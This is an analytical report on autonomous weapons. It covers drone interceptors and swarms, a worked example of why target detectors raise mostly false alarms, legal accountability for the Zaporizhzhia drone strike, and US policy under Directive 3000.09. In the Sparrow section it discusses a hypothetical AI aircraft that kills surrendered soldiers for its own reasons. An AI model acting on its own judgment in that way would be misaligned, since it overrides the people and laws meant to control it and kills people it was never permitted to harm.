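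The legal and moral objections are also weaker because the target, like the missiles that Phalanx shoots down, has nobody on board. The interceptor could still attack a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, or wreckage and unexploded charges could fall on people below. Commanders can reduce these risks by limiting where and how high an interceptor may fly and by giving it the positions of friendly aircraft, but friendly drones are hard to identify when both armies fly similar models.

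An interceptor can also lead to an attack on a person. Perennial Autonomy sells the U.S. Army the Bumblebee V2, a drone for use against other drones. An American officer quoted by Janes said it could destroy them in the air or follow them back to their launch point to identify the operator. Following a drone requires no decision to kill anyone, but if a commander then attacks whoever is at the launch point, the commander must make all the judgments the law requires for an attack on people.

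### Tested swarms and advertised ones

Manufacturers and journalists use "swarm" for almost any large group of drones. The word is more useful if it means drones that coordinate with one another, for example by dividing up targets or selecting which will attack first. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm in this sense, nor are a hundred that fly separate programmed routes.

Ukrainian units have used small drone swarms in combat. Software from the American company Swarmer lets the drones decide among themselves which will strike first and when. An officer whose unit had used it more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." The software reduces the number of pilots needed, but it does not by itself make the weapon autonomous, because a person still sets the target and orders the attack.

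The V2U may be a more independent example, because CSIS describes both "swarm-like" coordination and independent target selection. Drones that recognise one another's markings by camera can stay together without sending radio signals that an enemy could detect or jam, but they can exchange very little information that way. The six or so Molniyas in the Zaporizhzhia attack flew as a group without transmitting anything. They may have been coordinating visually or just following the same route.

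Much larger attacks remain plans. In August 2026, The Atlantic reported that Ukraine had prepared to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow's airports, but had stopped preparations in July. Its two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming, but a Ukrainian presidential official denied the project had existed (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*). Even if the plan was real, the drones would not necessarily have coordinated with one another, despite their number.

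Evidence of a working swarm would include how many drones took part, which actions they coordinated without an operator, and what happened when some of them failed or lost contact. A video of many drones taking off together does not provide this evidence. The 2024 attack near Lyptsi was not a swarm in this sense, because people controlled each machine remotely.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

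Suppose one or more drones search a district for targets and examine 1,000 objects. Ten are military vehicles, and the other 990 are things like cars, tractors and sheds. The software detects 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else.

It will find nine of the 10 military vehicles and raise about 20 false alarms (2 percent of 990). Only nine of the roughly 29 alarms, or 31 percent, will be correct. A drone with one warhead that attacked the first match it found would hit the wrong target about two times in three.

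The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that its software detects 90 percent of military vehicles and correctly clears 98 percent of other objects. But the important figure for someone driving a tractor is the share of the software's alarms that are correct. That share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of objects in the area that are military vehicles. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

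Limits on area and target type can greatly change the result. The detection rate is 90 percent throughout the table. The false-alarm rate is 2 percent except in the search for tanks, where it is assumed to be 0.2 percent because fewer civilian objects look like a tank.

| Search | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district: 1,000 objects, 10 of them military | 9 | About 20 | 31% |
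| A tenth of the district with the same mix: 100 objects, 1 military | About 1 | About 2 | 31% |
| A road that mainly the army uses: 100 objects, 10 military | 9 | About 2 | 83% |
| Whole district, tanks only: 1,000 objects, 4 of them tanks | About 4 | About 2 | 64% |
| Whole district after the military vehicles have left | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Shrinking the search area reduces the number of mistakes, but it makes each alarm more reliable only if the smaller area contains a higher proportion of military vehicles. A commander therefore needs to know what is in the area as well as how large it is. The last row is a reason to keep searches short and base them on recent reconnaissance, because the software cannot detect from its own error rate that the army has left.

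An army can also make the software more cautious by requiring a higher score before it raises an alarm. If this lowered the detection rate to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent, the original search would give six correct alarms and two false ones, and the drones would miss four military vehicles instead of one. When drones are cheap and targets are scarce, a commander may prefer the lower threshold, because the army loses only a drone in a mistaken strike, even though the strike may kill or injure the people in the wrongly flagged car. By one estimate Shumlianskyi cites, a Hornet drone sells for less than €5,000.

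Ukraine's battlefield tests suggested that real detectors may miss more than this. If the detection rate fell to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 percent, only one alarm in five would be correct.

The example also assumes that what the software is looking for is visible on camera, but a lorry's shape does not show its cargo. The human decision therefore matters more for the Hornet, which attacks supply traffic up to 250 kilometres behind the front, than it would for a drone that searched only for tanks. The operator would still need separate information about the cargo, such as intelligence about a convoy.

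Without an operator, no one checks the alarms. If a person with such information checked every alarm and accepted wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, about one time in 12, fewer than two of the 20 false alarms would lead to an attack.

Engineers have begun to build area limits into drones that select their own targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test, reported in September 2026, in which a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it while relying on a map that a person had drawn. Such a map can keep a search away from a village or a hospital, but only while the drone can determine its position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and snow hides the landmarks, a drone could cross the boundary without detecting that it had done so, so it would also need an instruction to stop searching when its position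 becomes uncertain.

Limiting a drone to a narrow area or a narrow type of target does not protect people from an operator who wants to hit a civilian object. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently limited to one petrol station and, within it, to the propane tanks.

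## Who answers for a killing that no operator ordered

Soldiers programmed the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia with a route to a petrol station, and its software was to pick the exact target after they could no longer intervene. If a pilot had steered it, investigators could look for the pilot and the officer who gave the order. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly or legally be held responsible for a wrongful death, and they disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such gaps. Part of the difficulty is that a person can be morally to blame for a death without having committed a crime.

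### Robert Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Enforcing the rules on whom to attack also requires being able to identify the people who broke them.

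Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one here.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, in which case whoever deployed it took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also come to act in ways its programmers neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them for those acts would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

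Armies prefer to hold **the commander** responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and answers for the deaths they cause. Sparrow thinks the same approach may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and a court would be punishing the officer for a decision the officer did not make.

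**The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, and on Sparrow's account punishment requires suffering that others would take seriously. Without such suffering, docking the machine's wages or destroying it would not punish it. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it into battle to spare human soldiers would still risk a person's life.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. The adults who send child soldiers do not fully control them, because the children make their own decisions, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility. An army could declare that the commander answers for whatever the machine does, but it would then risk punishing an officer unjustly. Without such a rule, nobody would answer to the victims. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong because it is unfair to either the officer or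 the victims.

The argument applies to machines with far more independence than the Molniya appears to have had. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Molniya's software, as Ukrainian officials describe it, matched camera images to a category that people had chosen. Nothing published suggests that it had aims of its own, so Sparrow's reasoning does not excuse its users.

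His forecast has held up better. He expected human approval of each attack to avoid the problem only for a time, because enemies would attack the radio link and armies would gain by letting their weapons continue without it. In Ukraine, jamming has led armies to do this.

### Replies to Sparrow

One common reply is that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it may hit the wrong people is responsible for taking that risk. International law already treats the use of child soldiers in roughly this way. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting, without having to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did.

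This reply works, but it makes the commander guilty of a lesser wrong, which is risking prisoners' lives rather than deciding to kill them. An officer who took a small, well-studied risk for a good reason may have done nothing wrong, and then the victims' families would still have nobody to blame.

Others propose to share responsibility among designers, testers, legal reviewers and commanders, or to have an officer formally accept it before launch. Either arrangement gives the victims' families someone to question and the army someone to discipline. But accepting responsibility in advance does not make a blameless officer guilty, and sharing it can give everyone an excuse. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, cites a description of this problem in ordinary air strikes (*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, 2025). The person estimating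 civilian casualties may feel that the commander forced the estimate down, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. Software involves more people in the decision, including those who label the training pictures.

Bo was answering Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who points out that existing weapons and soldiers also fail without anyone committing a crime. A normally reliable missile may malfunction, or a soldier may honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap, and he expects them to make fewer such mistakes. Bo replies that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors for comparison, and that weak accountability today doesn't justify accepting it in the future. She is right about the statistics, but without them it is also hard to show that the gap will grow.

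Sparrow allowed for accidents, but he objected to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible, a class in which he included anti-personnel mines. *Just War and Robots' Killings* accepts the same just-war framework but defends the use of some autonomous weapons, arguing that the central issue is whether they distribute risk fairly. By that test, a weapon that protected soldiers by endangering the people at a petrol station could be wrong even if an officer had agreed to take all the blame.

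### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person committed a defined crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, a person is guilty only if they acted "with intent and knowledge", unless another provision says otherwise. They must have meant to do what they did, and they must either have meant to cause the result or have been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

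An officer who bombs a barracks knowing that the cook's children are inside meets that standard for their deaths, even if the officer regrets them. An officer who thinks the children might be inside and bombs the barracks anyway is reckless. An officer who never considered whether children lived there, but should have, is negligent. Most mistakes by autonomous weapons are likely to raise questions about recklessness or negligence, because the people who launch them know that errors happen but don't know that a particular flight will produce one.

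Courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for guilt. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for some war crimes, and an ICRC commentary on Additional Protocol I reads the word "wilfully" as including it. The ICC has been stricter. In the case of another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga, it declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harmful outcome and accept the risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

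Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues for a broader reading that includes recklessness, because it would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But she also finds that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and software work together, because the software changes what its users perceive and understand. An operator who sees only a box marked "tank" may not have any particular risk in mind.

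The phrase "in the ordinary course of events" is harder to apply when many drones are launched. Suppose each drone has a 5 percent chance of hitting a civilian object. Someone who launches one drone can honestly say they did not expect it to hit one, but if the errors are independent, someone who launches 100 can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one will. Prosecutors might argue that whoever planned the campaign knew civilians would be hit, but they would have to persuade a court to consider the campaign as a whole and not just a single attack.

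Making negligence a war crime would close much of the accountability gap. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) reports that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow for negligent war crimes in their own law. Crootof, a law professor, opposes extending this to international law. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a criminal, and that prosecutors would either pick cases for political reasons or bring none.

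### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Military commanders can also be guilty of failing to control the people under them. Under this rule, called command responsibility, a commander is liable if a subordinate commits a crime and the commander has effective control over that subordinate, knows or has reason to know of the crime, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The Rome Statute's version includes crimes that military commanders "should have known" about, a less demanding standard than Article 30's.

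Crootof explains that hardly any of the elements of command responsibility fit when a weapon takes the subordinate's place. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime for the commander to prevent. The commander must also have effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent and punish, but nobody can punish a drone or recall one that has no radio link. It is also unclear what should count as a warning. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. If one drone hits a bus, a court would have to decide whether that puts commanders on notice about that drone, about every drone with the same software, or only about strikes on buses.

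Command responsibility still covers crimes by the soldiers who use the weapon. If a crew deliberately programs a drone to attack a market, the crew commits the crime, and a commander who knew and did nothing is responsible for failing to stop them. The doctrine leaves a gap in responsibility when no human subordinate has committed a crime.

Bo has looked at a different kind of failure to act. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a weapon programmed to attack tanks goes after a bus full of civilians, and a person who could stop it does not. Whether that person is guilty depends partly on how the law defines the crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that a person can apparently commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by a result, such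 as causing death. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks that way, but the Rome Statute prohibits directing or launching the attack, whatever the result. The ICC might therefore have more trouble convicting someone who merely watched.

Nobody could have stopped the Zaporizhzhia drone after launch, so any criminal failure to act, such as not withdrawing the model after a bad test, must have come earlier.

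### When the nearest person takes the blame

If blame is hard to place, it may fall on whoever was closest to the controls. Bo cites aviation research that found investigators and the public kept holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying. Madeleine Clare Elish, who did much of this research, calls the pilot's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers.

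Crootof gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The aircraft stalled so badly that its readings fell outside the range in which the stall alarm worked, and the alarm went silent. Each time the pilot began to correct the stall, the readings returned to that range and the alarm sounded again, suggesting that he was making things worse. The alarm's design helped cause his fatal mistake.

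Road accidents show the same pattern. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In an army, the person blamed could be a private who loads a route file prepared elsewhere and releases the drone, or an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target. That person may not know what the software was trained to find or how it performed in tests. A court could hold them responsible and take no action against the people who chose the targets, set the pace of work or ignored the test results. A rule that a human must approve every strike could make this worse if it made the operator legally responsible without giving them enough time or information to judge the strike.

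A low-ranking soldier can still be guilty. A private who knows that the route ends at a petrol station serving civilians has taken part in the attack, whatever software the drone carries, and obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence. Investigators therefore need to establish what each person knew and could have changed, from the launch crew upwards.

### Compensation without a criminal

A state is responsible for its violations of the law of war whether or not a guilty individual is found. International law attributes the acts of soldiers to their state. Crootof argues that the acts of an autonomous weapon are just as easy to attribute to the state that fields it, whether one compares the weapon to a soldier or a missile. The state then owes full reparation, which usually means money when people have died.

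In practice, states often avoid admitting responsibility. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed on Iran Air 655, but never admitted fault. Crootof suspects that states object more to the moral blame than to paying. She therefore proposes a category of "war torts", named after tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries. A war tort would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state must pay, whether or not anyone had committed a war crime.

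Crootof recommends strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which the state pays even if it took every reasonable care. Victims would not have to find out which of thousands of lines of code failed or who should have noticed. In the Iran Air case, for example, Crootof blames Aegis for labelling the airliner an F-14, while the official inquiry blamed the crew. Under strict liability, the families could receive compensation without anyone resolving that disagreement.

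Strict liability would also give states a reason to limit how often they use a weapon. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target. The army might owe nothing under a negligence rule if it could show that it took proper care with every launch. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay for about ten mistakes and would have to ask whether all 1,000 launches were worth it.

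A rich state could treat the payments Crootof proposes as a cost of war, which is why Crootof would keep criminal law for intentional and reckless attacks. Payments also don't condemn a guilty party as a trial can, and Human Rights Watch (2015) stressed that victims want this as well as compensation. It found that neither criminal nor civil law guaranteed adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons.

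An attack can kill civilians by mistake without violating the law of war if the attacker took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the target was military. The 2016 proposal covered only serious violations, so it might not cover such a case. Crootof (2022), in a second article, *War Torts*, extended the idea to lawful but unintended harm.

### Three versions of the Zaporizhzhia strike

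The public evidence does not establish what the people behind the Zaporizhzhia strike intended, so the table shows how the law would apply to three sets of assumed facts.

| Assumed facts | Launch crew and planners | Commanders | Makers | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They set the drone to hit civilian fuel sites | Liable if they knew the site was civilian | Liable if they ordered it, or knew and did not act | Liable only if they meant to help | Responsible |
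| They set it for military objects and it misclassified one | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Responsible if precautions were inadequate |
| The makers knew it was unreliable | Liable only if they knew too, and the court accepts recklessness | The same | Hard to convict at the ICC | Probably responsible |

Under the first set of facts, there is hardly a responsibility gap. Intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime under the Rome Statute, even though software was to choose between the tanks and the pumps. The crime would be complete even though the drone hit a wall first, because the statute prohibits directing the attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that the station was civilian and that the accused knew it. A petrol station can become a military objective if an army depends on it for fuel, so prosecutors would need evidence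 of who bought fuel there and what the planners had been told. A separate charge of attacking civilians would require proof that the people on the forecourt were the object of the attack.

The engineers are harder to convict. The Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so knowing that an army might misuse a product is not enough. Training software to recognise propane tanks does not prove that purpose, since military depots also have them. An instruction to collect pictures of city petrol stations would be much stronger evidence.

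The second version would be the clearest example of a gap. Suppose the planners sent the drone to find army fuel lorries, and the software mistook a propane tank for one. If they honestly believed it would attack only military vehicles, they lacked the intent the crime requires. Their commander could not then be held responsible for a subordinate's crime, because there would be none. Russia might still owe compensation if it had failed to take feasible precautions, for example by sending the drone through a part of the city full of similar-looking objects. This version fits the known evidence poorly, because Ukrainian officials say the programmed route led to the station itself.

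The result in the third version depends on who else knew about the fault. If the makers warned the army, the decision to use the drone in a city belonged to the commanders. Crootof's easy cases include the reckless use in an urban area of a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The case is harder under the ICC's strict reading of Article 30, because knowing that a drone often makes mistakes differs from knowing that it will hit civilians. If the makers hid the fault, the commanders could say they had been deceived, and the makers could say they never intended an attack on anyone in particular.

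Judges have sometimes inferred intent from the choice of an inaccurate weapon. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly for rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. The rockets scattered small bombs and could not hit a specific target from where they were fired, and the judges found that he knew the effects they would have. A drone that picked the wrong object most of the time might support the same inference, but one that was wrong 2 percent of the time probably would not. States have not agreed on the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate.

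### Which courts could hear the case

Ukrainian courts are the first option for a prosecution because the deaths were in Ukraine. They can try suspects who are absent, and Ukrainian criminal law recognises a form of intent in which a person foresees a harmful result and consciously allows it. This form of intent might help prosecutors with the third version of the facts.

The ICC also has jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian territory, even by citizens of countries such as Russia that have not joined it. It is meant to act when national courts cannot or will not. It has already pursued commanders for long-range attacks on civilian sites, issuing arrest warrants in 2024 for senior Russian officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. But the ICC does not try people in their absence, and Russia will not hand the officers over. When Ukraine joined the court in 2025, it declared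 that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens. If that declaration holds, a Hornet crew would not face the ICC for an attack like this one.

Courts in countries that allow universal jurisdiction, such as Germany, could prosecute a suspect who travelled there. All of these courts try individuals.

Fewer courts can hear a claim against Russia itself. The International Court of Justice needs a state's consent, and the European Court of Human Rights lost jurisdiction over new Russian acts in September 2022. The families can ask the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, to record their claims, but the register cannot order Russia to pay. Strict liability would make their claims easier to prove, but it would not help them collect a judgment.

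### What investigators can prove

The wreckage can link a drone to a type and sometimes to a supplier, but it reveals little about what anyone intended. The software may reveal more, since Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that its object-recognition code was still readable. A list of target categories would help distinguish the first version of the facts from the second. If the list included propane tanks, the software was looking for one as its makers intended, but if it included only military vehicles, targeting a propane tank was a mistake.

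A trained recognition model consists largely of numbers whose effects even its developers cannot easily describe, so reading the code will not fully explain a particular decision. Bo warns that this may make it impossible to prove what caused an attack. Investigators can partly address this by running the recovered software on pictures of the forecourt, taken from the drone's likely height and direction, and recording what it identifies. The results would show how the model tends to behave in such a place, but not exactly what it did on 6 July.

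For that they would need a flight log with the camera's pictures, the label and score the software gave each object, and the time it committed to a target. Meduza mentions no such log. A log could also show whether the drone had chosen a tank before hitting the wall.

Test records matter most for the third version, because they could show how often the software had failed, in what conditions, and who received the results. A bad result proves that a commander knew of the problem only if the commander saw it or had clear reason to ask about it. Even good results are not a complete defence, because, as Bo points out, an accuracy rate comes from a sample and may not hold in new surroundings. The records are presumably in Russia, so prosecutors would probably depend on intercepted messages, captured files or a defector.

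Investigators also need to show that nobody altered the digital evidence. The module was not encrypted, which let Ukrainian experts read it but would also have made it easier to change. A court would want a record of who held the computer from the moment it was recovered, and an exact copy made before anyone examined it, preferably one that outside experts could test.

Other strikes can help to show intent. Kostenko (2026) reported on 3 July, three days before the deaths, that Russian forces had begun using the autonomous Molniya in the city on a large scale (*Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). On 9 July another attack on a petrol station there killed one person and injured three (Kostenko, *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). If investigators could show that the same type of drone, with the same target list, had hit several stations, misclassification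 would be a much less plausible explanation. Without that evidence, the 9 July strike shows only that Russia hit another petrol station.

Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. Meduza's account of the Zaporizhzhia case reports the findings of Ukrainian forensic investigators but names no unit, operator or commander and does not mention a criminal case. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that no criminal case exists, since Ukrainian prosecutors routinely open war-crimes investigations after deadly strikes. Around Kherson, videos that Russian channels published helped the UN commission identify drone crews. A drone that transmits nothing leaves no such footage, so prosecutors would need other evidence to find the people who programmed it.

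## Limits set by governments and AI companies, 2012–2026

Courts can act only after an attack, and the people who planned the Zaporizhzhia strike may never face trial. Governments and AI companies have also tried to set limits in advance on what software may do without a person. The United States has had a written policy on this since 2012. In 2026 its defence department had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

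### What the American directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It was the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

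The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level of human judgment can vary with the weapon. A ship's captain under missile attack might exercise judgment by deciding when to switch Phalanx to automatic, while a drone crew with an hour to spare might examine each target. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Yet a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without further human intervention and sets out a process for approving them.

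The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat them. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator for more instructions. A jammed drone that runs out of time cannot ask, so it would have to break off the attack. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and notes that the lowest possible risk would mean never attacking.

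Some autonomous weapons also need a **senior review**. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. A tank-hunting drone would probably need one after being trained to attack lorries, but not after routine retraining on new pictures of tanks.

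| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An FPV drone that steers itself to a target the pilot marked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that defends a base or a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| A supervised gun that defends robot vehicles against drones | No |
| A jammer that selects and disables enemy drones by itself | No, because the force is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
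| A gun that selects people to shoot, even to defend a base | Yes |
| A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes |

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the requirements for human judgment, testing and compliance with the law of war still apply. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to notify legislators of waivers.

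Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a working group to advise on reviews and a flow chart showing which weapons need one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give project managers "a green light" (Breaking Defense, 2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official article (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged.

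The 2012 text said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets if it loses contact with its operator. The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission matters because of how jamming has since affected drones in Ukraine. A drone built to select new targets when jammed would still count as autonomous and need a review by three senior officials, but they could approve it.

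A review procedure has some advantages over a ban. Officials can approve a ship's missile defence and reject a badly tested drone, and no one has to predict what engineers will build. Its weakness is that the officials who judge the weapon belong to the organisation that wants it. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons it has applied the directive to, as DefenseScoop noted, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

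### The overdue revision of 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo urging the armed forces to become "AI-first". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the memo had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But the 2023 directive containing that requirement was still in force five months later, when President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave him 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy.

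Critics worried about what a quick revision might drop. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) objected to relying on a directive at all, because the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it without Congress. Horowitz, who was less worried, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress should write the human role into law.

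The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would make the review process law and define what human judgment involves. A system would have to let people supervise it and intervene or stop it, and it would have to keep records of how it selected targets. Read strictly, these conditions would exclude a drone like the Zaporizhzhia Molniya, which nobody could supervise or stop. The records would also give investigators much of the information they lack in that case.

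The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It also assigned performance checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

In October a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included some for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding matters for the directive, which requires weapons with AI to follow the department's AI principles.

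CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead criticizes the directive for covering too little. It argues for treating the software that links sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would be an obvious candidate. Such software does not currently have to go through a review as long as a person approves each target, even if it largely determines what a commander attacks.

### Buying programmes and a new command

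Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who signed the 2023 directive, announced the Replicator programme seven months later. It aimed to give the armed forces several thousand cheap "autonomous" systems within 18 to 24 months, with a final deadline of August 2025. Press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. One of the programme's best-known purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target. Replicator used "autonomous" in the engineers' sense, which does not require a system to choose its own targets, and many of these systems would not have needed a senior review under the directive.

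The same is true of most drones in the next programme, Drone Dominance, which aimed to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. It planned four rounds of competition, starting with 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each and ending with 150,000 at about $2,300. At the rate Ukraine planned to buy FPV drones in 2025, it would have bought as many as the first order in two and a half days. These figures are targets, and Replicator is a reason not to assume they will be met.

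In July 2026, Hegseth put the development of unmanned systems under a single manager (Williams (2026), *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

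An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The memo described the mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy.

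The directive would bind this command too. It forbids commanders to use or modify a non-exempt weapon without specific approval. Frequent updates would strain the review process. If a search-and-attack drone changed substantially every month, as drones in Ukraine sometimes do, one model would need 24 approvals a year, 12 for development and 12 for use. The Pentagon would have to update its drones less often, assign far more staff to the reviews, or interpret "substantially" very loosely.

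### Ukraine's case for fewer limits

Ukraine argues for more autonomy because it is short of soldiers and because drones are jammed. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's pre-war population. Ukraine has around a million people in its armed forces and too few soldiers to hold a front of about 1,200 kilometres, according to AsiaOne. Most drones still need a pilot, but the National Guard developer Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, greatly reducing the number of operators needed. Pilots could also launch from farther back, where Russia's Rubikon units would find it harder to kill them.

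Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, said Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027. But many Ukrainians are hesitant, and Euromaidan Press found people on both sides of the front uneasy about such weapons, especially if mistaken identifications could lead to friendly fire.

Ukraine's defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The same article adds that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rules are internal and have not been made part of a general framework. It is unclear, however, how Ukraine approved a drone with no radio link, which Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said had taken part in strikes in Crimea. The drone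 may have been an experiment outside the rules, or officials may have counted the choice of target before launch as verification.

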